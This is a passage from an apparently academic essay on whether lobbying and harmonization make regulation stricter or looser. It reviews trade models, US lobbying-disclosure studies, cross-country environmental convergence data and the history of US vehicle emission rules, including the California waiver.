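Some evidence suggests that producers in different countries do lobby for the same things. *The Political Economy of Deep Integration* (Maggi and Ossa, 2021) reviews work by the political scientist Alasdair Young on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, a trade and regulatory agreement that the United States and the EU negotiated over and then shelved. Young found that leading associations from both sides, including those of carmakers and chemical producers, submitted joint proposals for easing regulatory barriers, and that almost no businesses outside agriculture were opposed. Maggi and Ossa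 warn against reading too much into this, because their model predicts that strong lobbies will support agreements on process standards too. Joint lobbying does harm only when it is for looser rules.

The same negotiations are also evidence against the assumption that only producers organize. More than three million people in Europe signed a petition against the agreement, and in 2015 an estimated 250,000 marched in Berlin against it and a similar one with Canada. Consumers may stay quiet about an obscure technical standard, but here they helped to stop the whole agreement.

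### When different rules cost firms money

An agreement in Maggi and Ossa's model need not produce a uniform rule. Governments jointly choose a level for each country, and the levels coincide in the examples above only because the countries are identical. The model also leaves out the cost of making different versions of a product for different countries, so producers have no reason to want uniformity. Maggi and Ossa expect, but did not prove, that with such a cost an agreement might loosen rules in some countries and tighten them in others, though strong lobbies would still make rules looser on average.

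*Harmonization...What Else?* (Maggi and Mrázová, 2024) adds the missing cost, a fixed cost that firms pay when countries' product standards differ. In the model, countries want different standards, but this cost may lead governments to adopt the same one without any agreement. In an invented example, a strict standard is worth $40 million a year to each of two countries, and a country whose standard differs from its neighbor's pays $60 million a year in higher prices because firms must make a separate version for it. If both start with the lax standard, neither will switch alone, since it would lose $20 million a year. If both start with the strict one, neither will leave it. The countries may therefore be stuck with the lax standard even though both would prefer the strict one.

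In that case an agreement helps by letting them switch together. Maggi and Mrázová find that under some conditions such coordination is all an agreement can offer, and that its role tends to be smaller when countries sell each other similar products. They also find that countries can end up with the same standard when they would do better with different ones. An agreement would then be useful for keeping their standards different, though people usually expect agreements to make rules more alike.

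They then examined what they call the "Pop Critique", the charge that corporate lobbying produces harmful harmonization, and found only limited support for it. This doesn't contradict Maggi and Ossa, because governments can weaken their rules without making them the same, as in the two-country example, or adopt the same rule without weakening it. The finding gives some reason to doubt that lobbying pushes countries into too much uniformity, but it is less reassuring about how strict the uniform rule will be.

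The key assumption here is Maggi and Mrázová's fixed cost, which firms pay whenever rules differ at all. *The "New" Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2021) lets the cost rise with the difference between product versions, so governments can save firms money by bringing their rules closer together without adopting a single rule. That seems more realistic for cars, where a small difference in a limit may require only a software change and a large one a different engine.

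### Uniform rules and free-riding

In the models described so far, lobbying costs producers nothing and its strength is fixed. In the accounting paper *Lobbying and uniform disclosure regulation*, Friedman and Heinle (2016) instead assume that firms pay to lobby. They find that a uniform rule can then be stricter, because firms leave the lobbying to one another.

Friedman and Heinle model financial disclosure rules for two firms. Each firm has an insider, such as a dominant shareholder, who can take money from it at the other investors' expense. The strictness of a rule is the probability that it stops the insider. The insiders lobby the regulator for weaker rules and bear the cost of lobbying themselves. The regulator weighs the harm from theft against the cost of regulating, which lobbying increases, and also incurs a penalty, *k*, for treating the two firms differently. If *k* is zero,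 the regulator writes a separate rule for each firm. As *k* grows without limit, the two rules converge.

The insider's lobbying works out as

(*D*/*c*) × (1 + *k*)/(1 + 2*k*),

where *D* is the amount the insider could take and *c* measures how costly lobbying is. With separate rules the fraction equals 1, and with a uniform rule it falls to one half. All of an insider's effort goes into weakening his own firm's rule in the first case, but half of it benefits the other firm in the second. Each insider therefore does half as much and hopes the other will do the rest.

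In an example with two identical firms, each has *D* equal to 0.8 and *c* equal to 2, and every dollar an insider takes costs the other investors two dollars. Without lobbying, the regulator would choose a rule that stops the insider 80 percent of the time. Lobbying reduces this to 40 percent under separate rules but only to 60 percent under a uniform one.

Uniformity works less well when firms differ. If the average amount an insider can take stays at 0.8, but one insider can take 1.4 and the other 0.2, separate rules would stop the first 70 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. A uniform rule would stop both 60 percent of the time, which is stricter on average but weaker for the firm that most needs regulating. With these values, a legislature that wanted to limit both theft and the cost of regulation would choose complete uniformity only if the larger amount were less than about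 four times the smaller.

Bringing lobbies together under one rule has opposite effects in the two models. In Maggi and Ossa's model, governments that set product standards jointly add up the influence of producers in every country, which gives producers more weight. In Friedman and Heinle's accounting model, each firm decides how much to spend on lobbying, and a common rule reduces the influence it gets for its money. Neither model includes a firm that wants a stricter rule, as an exporter might under the California effect.

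The free-riding also depends on Friedman and Heinle's explicit assumption that insiders cannot form lobbying groups. If an association chose the lobbying for both of the identical firms, it would count the benefit to both. Each firm would then lobby as much as under separate rules, and the uniform rule would stop insiders only 40 percent of the time. American carmakers already have such an association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and the joint transatlantic proposals suggest that associations can also cooperate across borders. A uniform rule is therefore more likely to weaken lobbying in industries whose firms have not organized.

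## What lobbying records show about which firms back strict rules

Most of the formal models above treat producers as opponents of strict rules. Researchers can check this against what firms ask for, because companies that lobby the US federal government must file reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The filer reports the amount spent, picks a topic from a list of 76 and describes the specific issues in its own words.

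### The 2009 tobacco law

In 2009 Congress debated a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate how companies make and market tobacco. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the dominant company in the industry, was the bill's most vocal supporter. Its strongest opponents were smaller cigarette makers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." The bill passed as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which restricted advertising and required every cigarette company to pay for testing and reporting.

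The economists Macedoni and Weinberger use this law to introduce their explanation of why large companies support strict regulation. A team of lawyers to handle the advertising rules might cost a cigarette company about $500,000. Philip Morris may need a somewhat larger team than a rival a fifth of its size, but not one five times as large. The rules therefore cost the smaller company more per packet sold, and the makers of discount brands may be unable to afford them.

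Philip Morris may also have had a simpler motive, since the owner of the best-known brand probably loses least when nobody can advertise freely. Either way, the company supported the law because of how it would affect competitors. Its support is an example of a firm wanting a strict rule, but it is not evidence that the firm wanted a uniform one.

### How a firm gains from a cost it has to pay

In a hypothetical industry with $1 billion in annual sales, one large firm sells $400 million and twelve small firms sell $50 million each. After production costs, each firm keeps 20 percent of its sales, from which it pays $8 million a year in fixed costs. A new rule raises those fixed costs to $12 million.

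The small firms would now lose money, so some of them close, and their customers are divided among the remaining firms in proportion to each firm's size. After four have closed, the other eight small firms break even. The large firm also pays the extra $4 million, but its sales have risen to $500 million.

| | Before the rule | Rule adds $4 million to each firm's fixed cost | Rule raises every firm's unit cost by 10 percent |
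|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms in business | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Profit of each small firm | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Profit of the large firm | $72 million | $88 million | $72 million |

The example follows the model in *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024), which covers many countries and a whole range of firm sizes. If a rule adds the same fixed cost to every firm, the model implies that tightening it slightly benefits firms whose sales exceed the average for firms that stay in business and harms the rest. A rule that raises every firm's unit costs by the same percentage leaves profits unchanged, because all firms raise their prices together and customers spend the same total on fewer goods. In a later summary, Macedoni and Weinberger write that firms of all sizes will resist such rules. Resistance is more plausible than the indifference the model implies,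 since customers often spend less when prices rise.

The government in this model gives extra weight to profits, as in Maggi and Ossa's model, but it can favor large firms over small ones. If it does, it may set stricter rules than a government concerned only with consumers would. An international agreement can then tighten product standards, because each government adopts a rule that helps the other's large companies in exchange for one that helps its own. Maggi and Ossa reach the opposite result partly because the producers in their model are all alike.

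By Macedoni and Weinberger's reasoning, large companies that complain about a patchwork of rules might benefit from it. Making a second version of a product is a fixed cost, so if two firms sell in the same ten states and one is five times the size of the other, the smaller firm pays five times as much per unit for that version. The large firm would be worse off if its rivals were local companies that sold in only one state, because they would have only one rule to meet.

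### Coding the disclosures

Lobbying disclosure forms have no field for whether the filer supports or opposes a rule. In the 2024 version of their study, Macedoni and Weinberger sorted about 3,000 reports by hand. They counted a company as supporting regulation if it wanted stricter rules or opposed weakening existing ones, and as opposing regulation if it resisted stricter rules or wanted looser ones. They marked reports that fit neither category as unknown, then used the hand-sorted reports to train a program that classified all the others.

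Searching for the words "support" and "oppose" would have produced many errors. One company reported supporting a congressional resolution that disapproved of the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, so the company was probably against regulation. Another company gave no opinion of its own but listed a resolution whose title expressed opposition to an EPA rule.

The newest version of the study, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026), covers more than 20,000 lobbying reports. A program classified the reports with 86 to 87 percent accuracy, and Macedoni and Weinberger matched the results to company accounts. Among firms with the same amount of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales are 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than those at the 25th. The pattern is the same when size is measured by employment or market share. It is stronger in concentrated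 industries such as beverages, tobacco and clothing, where firms gain more from a competitor's exit, and in industries where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as pharmaceuticals and toys.

Large firms might also support rules because they expect to shape the details, want to advertise their quality, or care about their reputation. Macedoni and Weinberger tested these explanations with data on lobbying budgets, research spending and ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, and the link between firm size and support for rules remained.

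Among firms of the same size, those with a lot of physical capital and debt tend to oppose regulation. A chemical company that has spent billions on specialized equipment may have to rebuild it to meet a new rule, while a technology company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more cheaply. In the 2024 version, the effect of size came from information companies and from wholesale and retail trade, while the opposition of capital-intensive firms came from manufacturing and trade. If these sector results still hold, the theory that large firms back strict rules to drive out small ones fits privacy and AI better than it fits cars and chemicals.

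The direction of the main result is more trustworthy than its size. In the 2024 baseline estimate, a company with ten times another's sales was less than half a percentage point more likely to support regulation. The new figure comes from a different sample and compares firms with equal capital, but it is so much larger that the choice of method clearly matters a lot. The 2024 program may also have missed many opponents. It classified about 97 percent of the reports with a clear position as supporting regulation, compared with 79 percent among those that people had sorted by hand, though the two shares need not match because the hand-sorted reports came from selected topics.

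Companies also choose how to describe their lobbying in these reports. A firm lobbying for a popular cause has reason to say so, while one trying to weaken a safety rule can write that it discussed "issues related to" the rule. Macedoni and Weinberger found that ExxonMobil supported stricter regulation in every report where they could determine its position. The finding may be accurate for the methane rules the company has publicly endorsed, but it would be surprising if ExxonMobil had never lobbied against a regulation.

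Macedoni and Weinberger needed financial data, so they could use only companies listed on a stock exchange. Their sample therefore leaves out trade associations and the small businesses most likely to close because of a fixed cost. They did find that more small firms closed in more heavily regulated industries, and that these industries tended to become more concentrated, though they accept that this does not prove regulation was the cause.

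Firms that want strict rules also may not get them. Law and McLaughlin, in *Industry Size and Regulation*, compared industries across American states and found that the number of regulatory restrictions had no statistically significant link to average firm size or to the share of workers employed by the largest firms. If large firms regularly got the rules they supported, there would probably be some link, although a count of restrictions is a weak measure of how strict each one is.

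### Company positions on the 2009 climate bill

Macedoni and Weinberger generalize Kennard's 2020 argument about climate policy. In Kennard's argument, a rule raises the cost of each unit more for some firms than for others, because some have older equipment or buy electricity in regions that depend on coal.

The aluminum industry split in this way over the cap-and-trade bill the House passed in 2009. Energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing aluminum, yet Alcoa was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Noranda Aluminum, one of its main American competitors, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law. In Colorado, the electricity company Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. Xcel then found that the requirement cost its biggest competitors, the owners of older gas plants, far more than it cost Xcel, and in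 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one.

In Kennard's model, two firms sell the same product, and a rule raises the market price by a third of their combined increase in unit cost. If the rule costs one firm $1 a unit and the other $3, the price rises by $1.33, and the first firm sells more units and earns more on each. If the rule costs the second firm only $1.50, the price rises by 83 cents and both firms lose. A firm therefore wants a stricter rule only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much per unit.

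Kennard tested the argument on 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries. A company counted as a supporter only if it had both reported lobbying on the bill and publicly endorsed it, a stricter test than relying on the wording of its disclosure. Kennard then measured the share of each company's competitors in places with coal reserves or coal-heavy electricity. When that share was one standard deviation above the mean, the company was about 70 percent more likely than the average firm to lobby for the bill. The study controls for the company's own location and finances, but Kennard presents the result as a correlation.

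Share prices fit the same account. After the House vote, manufacturers' shares did worse on average than overall market movements would have predicted, but in many industries a minority of firms' shares did better than predicted.

In Kennard's model, using free emission allowances to win over a rule's opponents can result in a weaker rule than before. If the allowances go to the firms with the highest costs, the low-cost firms lose the advantage that made them support the rule.

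Kennard's argument also suggests that lobbying records understate support for regulation when a government is hostile to it. Companies that would gain from a rule have little reason to spend money lobbying for it when it is unlikely to pass, while opponents must keep spending to block it. During George W. Bush's presidency, nearly all corporate lobbying on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came from companies that opposed American participation.

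In the European Union, the strongest lobbying seems to come from opponents of strict rules. Lastra (2023) finds that the most carbon-intensive companies, and those from countries with lenient rules, try hardest to influence EU climate policy, and concludes that business pressure at the EU level is unlikely to make that policy stricter. This is compatible with Kennard's finding, because Kennard explains which firms favor a rule and Lastra measures which lobby hardest. But Lastra's result is a reason not to expect firms like Alcoa to always decide the outcome when countries negotiate a common rule.

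### Drone companies and local bans

The Federal Aviation Administration regulates drone safety in the United States but leaves privacy and land use to state and local governments. Yue and Wang (2023), in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting*, counted 797 local bans in 27 states. Most prohibited flights over places such as parks, schools and private property, and a few cities, including New York, banned drones entirely.

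Four trade associations responded by lobbying state governments to override local drone rules, a tactic that political scientists call venue shifting. By 2019, sixteen states had passed such laws. Utah's 2017 law barred local governments from making any rule on the private use of drones. Florida's law, passed the same year, let local governments keep rules against nuisance, voyeurism, harassment and property damage.

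Yue and Wang followed all fifty states from 2013 to 2019 and found that the associations hired more lobbyists in states with more local drone bans. The increase was larger where the state voted more Republican than the places with bans, and where the state had already overridden local rules on e-cigarettes or sharing-economy companies. States where the associations had more lobbyists were also more likely to override local bans. Local bans do not appear at random, so Yue and Wang reweighted their data using the number of very windy days, when drones are more likely to crash and provoke a ban. That correction depends on a single variable and may not remove every political difference between states.

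The associations went to the level of government where they expected to win, and opponents of industry do the same. Yue and Wang recall that American activists who could not persuade national officials to stop building nuclear power plants had more success with state and local governments. Switching between levels is weak evidence of bad faith, because few people in politics have a fixed view on which government should decide.

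### Would firms want one rule if the varied rules were lenient?

Companies that complain only about strict states may still want uniformity, because they can sell a product that meets the strict rules in lenient states too. But critics also say that companies use differences between rules when they benefit from them, and the record gives some support for this. Noranda, for example, threatened to move to Mexico, which would have taken advantage of differences between national climate rules. Kennard also argues that multinational companies can gain from such differences, because a strict rule at home raises the price of materials for competitors that buy them there, while a multinational can buy from its operations abroad. A multinational in that position may sincerely support a strict national rule but not want a global one.

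The drone associations' behavior fits the charge too. Yue and Wang describe the associations' aim as nullifying local restrictions. A single state rule against flying over schools would also have made the rules uniform, and in states with many local bans of this kind it would have kept much of the protection. A drone company cannot comply with a ban by making a different version of its product, so the ban itself probably cost it far more than the differences between local rules did.

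Companies might reply that a strict state imposes costs on workers, shareholders and customers elsewhere, while a lenient state generally does not. Whether that is true depends on how firms set prices. In Maggi and Ossa's model, a small country's consumers pay the whole cost of its product standard. The objection is stronger when a firm sells one version nationwide at a single price, because customers in lenient states then pay part of the cost.

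One could test the two accounts by looking at rules that differ from state to state but are each cheap to meet. Suppose ten states each require a different label, and the labels themselves cost nothing. If each extra version costs $150 million a year, as in the earlier example, the firm would pay $1.35 billion a year for nine extra versions, solely because the labels differ. A firm that sincerely wanted uniformity would lobby hard for a common label, while one that used the patchwork as an excuse for weaker rules would lobby little.

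Lobbying on trade agreements comes closest to this test. Macedoni and Weinberger cite research by Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, who found that nearly all firms that lobby on regional trade agreements support them, with large multinationals in the lead. These agreements often cover product rules, so the finding suggests broad demand for common rules even where no country's rule is especially strict. But the agreements also cut tariffs and open foreign markets, and a company could want one for those reasons alone.

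### Why disclosures rarely separate the two wishes

Macedoni and Weinberger classify companies by whether they want more or less regulation, but a request for a common rule often involves both. The $50 national rule in the earlier example raises average protection nationwide but halves it in the four strict states. A company that lobbied for that rule would probably write that it supported federal legislation, and a reader would code the company as favoring regulation.

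Macedoni and Weinberger cite a report that reads "Worked in support of GMO labeling legislation" as one clear case of support for regulation. The wording does not identify the bill. The company may have been supporting a strict state bill like Vermont's, or the federal act that replaced Vermont's labeling law with a weaker one.

The 2024 version also leaves out any company that lobbied both for and against regulation on the same topic in the same year. This makes the statistics cleaner, but it probably removes companies that ask for a federal standard while fighting stricter proposals, and those companies matter most for the question of uniformity. Federal records also omit state and city lobbying. According to Yue and Wang, 32 states do not require lobbyists to report what they spend, and cities generally do not require reports. A company could ask for a single rule in Washington and for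 lenient ones in state capitals, and a researcher using federal disclosures would see only the first request.

In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier searched federal lobbying reports for "preemption" to find lobbying on federal preemption of state AI rules, but nearly all the matching reports were irrelevant. Most concerned financial institutions and dated from before mid-2025, when preemption became a prominent issue for AI.

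Kim (2025) uses language models to estimate the positions of interest groups on individual bills in Congress from 2009 to early 2023. Researchers could use these estimates to compare support for bills that would override state law with support for similar bills that would not. Support for a bill with both a strict standard and a ceiling on state rules would still be ambiguous, since a company might back it for the ceiling and merely tolerate the standard.

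## Comparisons across countries and states: do standards converge up or down?

Lobbying records show what companies ask for, but not how the rules change. To track those changes, political scientists and economists have compared standards across many countries, or across the American states, over several decades. Standards converge when they become more alike. Two countries can converge on the stricter of their rules, the laxer one or something in between, so researchers have to measure similarity and strictness separately.

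### Growing more alike

Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, asked whether the environmental policies of 24 countries converged between 1970 and 2000, and why. The countries were fourteen western European members of the EU, Norway, Switzerland, five eastern European countries, the United States, Mexico and Japan. Experts in each country reported on 40 policies, from limits on lead in gasoline to the protection of soil. On average, a policy existed in 11 percent of the countries in 1970, 46 percent in 1990 and 78 percent in 2000. By then Denmark and the Netherlands each had 39 of the 40 policies. The United States had 17, the fewest, though a count of national policies probably misses much of what American states do.

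The political scientists then scored all 276 possible pairs of countries for similarity. A pair earned a point if both countries had a policy, another if both used the same kind of instrument, such as a tax or an emission limit, and part of a point depending on how close their limits or tax rates were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.04 in 1970 to 0.56 in 2000, and pairs of EU members reached 0.64. The average for the exact limits and rates alone reached only 0.33, so governments had become much more alike in what they regulated than in how strictly they regulated it.

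Two countries that both lacked a policy earned no points for it, although a company selling in both would have found no difference between them. The low score for 1970 therefore mostly reflects an absence of rules and understates how uniform the countries were. Much of the later rise reflects the introduction of rules.

Stricter rules can also make countries less alike for a time. Countries' limits on carbon monoxide from cars varied more than three times as much in 1990 as in 1980, relative to the average limit, mainly because of a few outlying countries. By 2000 they varied slightly less than in 1980.

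### Which way the limits moved

In *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* (2011), Holzinger and Sommerer recorded every change that 24 countries made to 17 numerical limits and targets from 1970 to 2005. Of the 918 changes, 865 made the limit or target stricter and 53 made it looser.

The upward changes include every country's first limit, however lax. This is reasonable because any limit is stricter than none, but a wave of first limits could hide a weakening of older ones. A year later, Holzinger and Sommerer's *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?* reported how many countries had each limit in 1970 and in 2005. The increase is a rough count of first limits, and the remaining upward changes are cases where a government tightened an existing limit.

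| Type of limit | First limits (approximate) | Tightened (approximate) | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products: car exhaust, fuel, truck noise | 126 | 424 | 19 |
| Air pollution from large combustion plants | 64 | 55 | 1 |
| Industrial discharges into water | 70 | 40 | 23 |
| Highway noise and recycling targets | 54 | 32 | 10 |

About a third of all changes were first limits. Among the rest, governments tightened a limit roughly ten times as often as they loosened one, so the upward trend holds whether or not first limits count as tightening. Sixteen of the 19 loosened product limits came from a change in how countries tested cars, which raised the permitted number of grams without relaxing the rule.

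Discharges into water are the exception, with more than a third of changes to existing limits going downward. These were also the only limits on products or factories in the study for which the EU had no common rule. The EU did have rules for combustion plants, where governments loosened a limit just once. The contrast suggests a common rule stops governments from relaxing standards, but Holzinger and Sommerer have another explanation. Much of the loosening was in Mexico and eastern Europe. Most eastern European governments had adopted extremely strict limits for their reputation and never enforced them, and in the 1990s they replaced them with limits they considered realistic. Rivers may well have become cleaner despite the weaker legal limits.

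The same problem could affect every upward change in the table, because a limit set in law may not be enforced. Holzinger and colleagues warn that governments that lag behind have a reason to adopt strict standards for show and then cheat on them to protect their industries. They suggest that there may be a race to the bottom in how governments carry out environmental laws, even if there is none in the laws themselves.

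For several water pollutants, the average limit also became weaker as more countries adopted one. In 1980, eight countries limited zinc in industrial discharges, at an average of 2.2 milligrams per liter. By 2000, sixteen did, and the average had risen to 3.4. Whether this counts as weakening depends on the comparison, as it did with the federal label for genetically modified food, because the average limit was looser but twice as many countries had one.

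### Did common rules push standards up?

To explain the upward changes, Holzinger and Sommerer compared the countries year by year, allowing for income, energy use, green parties and other national differences. EU members made about 39 percent more upward changes a year than otherwise similar nonmembers. Countries also made more upward changes after joining international environmental agreements. Trade's share of a country's economy had no detectable effect.

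In a later analysis, however, Holzinger and Sommerer found that countries that depended more on trade tightened their limits less often, though the link was statistically significant in only some versions of the calculation. They caution that this does not mean these countries loosened their limits more often. The finding would fit a milder form of the race to the bottom, in which competition leads governments to tighten standards more slowly but not to loosen them.

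The 2008 study of country pairs gives a similar ranking of causes. Pairs in which both countries belonged to the EU converged by about three percentage points more per decade than other pairs. Joining the same international agreements also mattered, but the volume of trade between two countries did not. Countries that belonged to the same international organizations also grew more alike where no binding rule existed. For example, Hungary copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in industrial discharges. Holzinger and colleagues attribute such cases to governments learning from one another, though countries that join the same organizations may also have had similar aims from the start.

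Stricter national limits may also have led to EU rules, because the EU tended to act after national rules had begun to spread. Three of the 24 countries limited sulfur in heating oil in 1970, and eight did by 1974, the year before the EU set a common limit. The average national limit had also been getting stricter. So some of the rise would probably have happened without the EU.

Holzinger and Sommerer call the pattern a "race to Brussels". They compare harmonization to a cartel, except that the law binds every member, so no firm or government can gain by quietly dropping out. As in Johnston's account of the Clean Air Act, manufacturers may want such a rule more for protection from competitors in laxer places than for relief from a patchwork of rules. Holzinger and Sommerer concede that their data cannot show which motive prevailed.

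Most of the EU rules in these studies were floors, which let members set stricter limits, as Germany did for combustion plants. The association between common rules and rising standards is therefore mostly evidence about floors, not about the ceilings that companies usually want. Car exhaust limits are the main exception, since from 1989 the EU set a single level that members could not tighten. The average carbon monoxide limit in the 24 countries still fell from 5.7 grams per kilometer in 1990 to 2.5 in 2005, so standards can also become stricter under a ceiling.

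Lists of adopted rules can show that standards rose under harmonization, but not whether some countries would have gone further without the ceiling. They leave out national limits that EU law prevented and proposals that governments dropped because a common rule was on its way.

The EU is also an unusual legislator because its treaties require the Commission to start from a high level of protection when it proposes single-market rules on health, safety, the environment or consumers. The US Congress has no such duty. By 2004, seventeen of the 24 countries were EU members, and the non-members Norway and Switzerland often followed EU law. A study dominated by these countries is therefore weak evidence of what a legislature without that duty would do.

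### Weighting by trading partner

The studies of 24 countries measured how much each country trades, but the California effect depends on where a country sells its goods. A country that sends all its cars to places without exhaust limits may trade as much as one that sends them all to Germany, but only the second country's carmakers have to build cleaner cars.

Weighting by trading partner solves this. For each country, the researcher multiplies its exports to each market by the strictness of that market's rule and adds up the results. Suppose Country A exports $10 billion of cars a year, half to a market that scores 4 for strictness and half to markets that score 0. Country B exports $100 million, all to the strict market. In billions of dollars, A scores 5 × 4 = 20 and B scores 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. By this measure A faces more pressure, because more of its car production already meets the strict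 rule and more of its firms might lobby for that rule at home.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, tested whether car exports to strict markets lead developing countries to adopt stricter exhaust limits. They graded each country's 2008 limits from 0 to 4, based on the EU's Euro 1 to Euro 4 standards. Their sample of 147 countries left out all EU members and most other rich countries, which they included only as export markets. Countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets between 2003 and 2007 had stricter limits of their own in 2008.

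When the analysis also accounted for the number of cars on the road, which reduced the sample to 112 countries, a typical difference in exports (one standard deviation) raised the odds of being a grade stricter by 90 percent. A country with an even chance of reaching the next grade would then have about a 66 percent chance. A similar difference in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 45 percent, but that link disappeared once the analysis accounted for the country's general openness to trade and investment.

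Perkins and Neumayer then compared each country with itself from 1993 to 2008, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as a government's long-standing concern for clean air. Exports to strict markets were still associated with stricter limits the following year. Investment was not, but the investment data had so many gaps that the test was unlikely to detect an effect.

The result is good evidence that standards follow car exports, but weaker evidence that carmakers' lobbying is the reason. A government might copy the rules of its biggest export market, or want to help its firms sell more there. Some countries also have legal reasons to follow the EU. Turkey, for example, exports many cars to EU countries, but it also agreed to adopt EU product rules as part of its customs union with the EU.

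Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (2013) studied 129 countries, rich and poor, from 1980 to 2000 to find when each first adopted exhaust limits strict enough to require a catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. Forty-six countries had adopted such limits by 2000 and 67 by 2009, and none had repealed them.

Saikawa measured the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with such limits. By this measure Country B in the example, with 100 percent, faces more pressure than Country A, with 50 percent. The share shows how far an industry depends on strict markets, while the other measure shows how much it sells in them. Both gave the same result, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on how pressure was calculated.

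In Saikawa's data, a country that sent all its car exports to markets with limits had about six times the yearly odds of adopting them as a country that sent none there, other things equal. Only about 1 percent of countries without limits adopted them in a typical year, so that would mean a chance of roughly 6 percent. EU membership, which required countries to have the limits by the end of the 1990s, raised the odds about seventeenfold. A binding common rule was therefore more strongly associated with adoption than even the largest possible difference in exports.

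Countries with few export markets and a small share of each were also more likely to adopt limits. Saikawa attributes this to their carmakers using cleaner technology to stand out from competitors. Saikawa also interviewed 41 people in China, including car industry managers, researchers and local officials. They reported that companies that already had the technology lobbied for European limits. The central government adopted the limits in 2000 against strong opposition from other domestic firms. These interviews are the most direct evidence in the two studies that the political half of the California effect works as Vogel described.

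Saikawa removed each country from the data once it adopted its first limits, so the study cannot show whether governments later tightened them. Perkins and Neumayer's grades provide that evidence for developing countries. Both studies cover a single product that is traded internationally in large numbers and is expensive to redesign, the kind of product for which the California effect should be strongest. Perkins and Neumayer say that their result does not extend to rules on factories.

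### American states and California

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, tested for the effect using the cost of reducing pollution in each American state from 1977 to 1994, rather than vehicle exhaust limits. They used a model of yardstick competition, in which people judge their own government by comparing it with others. If California led the country, abatement costs in other states should have followed changes in California's. They found "at best a minor role for California", and its immediate neighbors in particular did not seem to use it as a guide.

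This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Most spending on pollution control pays for equipment in factories and power plants, so it mainly reflects process standards, while the California effect concerns product standards. Costs also measure strictness only indirectly. They rise when a state gains a refinery as well as when it tightens a rule, so researchers have to separate the two effects.

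A state might also respond to a neighbor's laxer pollution rule by cutting a tax, which a study of pollution rules alone would miss. Fredriksson, List and Millimet, in *Chasing the Smokestack*, used data on the states for the same years but allowed for competition through three policies at once. They found important interactions between policies and concluded that studies of a single policy may understate how strongly states react to each other. The lack of a visible race in pollution rules is therefore weak evidence that states do not compete for industry.

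### Rules that start from nothing

In 1970 most of the 24 countries had few environmental rules to weaken, so almost any change had to be toward stricter rules. Holzinger and colleagues therefore warn against applying their results to other fields. They cite research that found competition between countries was the main force spreading market-friendly tax policies. Governments had long taxed capital, so they had rates to cut, and competition did push those rates down.

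Counting privacy and AI laws from a time when few governments had any would almost automatically show a strong upward trend, whatever companies had lobbied for, as it would for environmental policy counted from 1970. A more useful test would be whether governments later tighten or loosen the laws they already have, as in the columns for tightened and loosened limits above. For privacy and AI laws, though, someone would have to judge whether each amendment made the law stricter.

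## Case history: vehicle emissions

Car exhaust limits have tended to follow car exports, but data on many countries do not record what carmakers asked for. In the United States, carmakers have argued with state and federal officials about emission limits for more than sixty years and have changed their minds about a national rule several times.

### The laws of 1965 and 1967

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, when smog over Los Angeles was getting worse. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, car companies at first opposed any limits, and once California had adopted some, they argued that the state was a special case and that neither Congress nor other states needed to follow. The companies called for national standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits a few years later.

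Car companies did not ask for a national rule as soon as California's limits gave them two sets of requirements to meet, as they would have if they had simply disliked variety. California had only about a tenth of the country's population, and an equally strict national rule would have meant cleaning up the cars sold everywhere else too. In the earlier example with ten states, a manufacturer facing one strict state accepts a national rule only if it costs no more than a quarter as much per unit as that state's rule. The prospect of separate rules in New York and Pennsylvania raised the cost that manufacturers would accept, as the theory of defensive preemption predicts.

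In 1965 Congress let the federal government set emission limits for new cars, and officials chose limits for 1968 models that closely followed California's. States could still set stricter limits until the Air Quality Act of 1967 took that freedom away from every state except California. The Senate committee's report on the 1967 bill, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quoted in its 2025 filing, described carmakers as adamant that they needed "a single national standard". The committee still allowed the exception for California, reasoning that with "only one potential variation" the industry could limit disruption and keep costs down.

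The first federal limits were strict by two of the three yardsticks. They roughly matched the strictest state rule and were far stricter than the population-weighted average, since about nine in ten Americans lived in states with no limits at all. It is less certain how they compare with what would have happened without a federal law. New York, Pennsylvania and other large states might have copied California within a few years, but it is hard to believe that all fifty would have. Still, for the next ten years, the federal ceiling prevented every state except California from responding to its own smog with a stricter limit on new cars.

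### How the California waiver works

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but lets the EPA waive the ban for California. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the EPA Is Attacking California's Clean Car Standards (Again)* describes the usual sequence. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, studies the options and adopts a standard. The state then asks the EPA for a waiver, which it needs to enforce the standard.

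The EPA must grant California the waiver unless it finds one of three problems. It can refuse if California had no reasonable basis for judging that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones, if the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if companies would have too little time to develop the technology. It cannot refuse merely because it would have chosen a laxer rule.

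In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones. A state that does so must give carmakers two model years' notice and copy the standards exactly, so it cannot create a third standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned it could cope with two standards but not more. The arrangement limits how many versions of a car a company might have to build, but not how many cars must meet the stricter standard. That number can grow whenever another state's legislature or regulator adopts California's standards.

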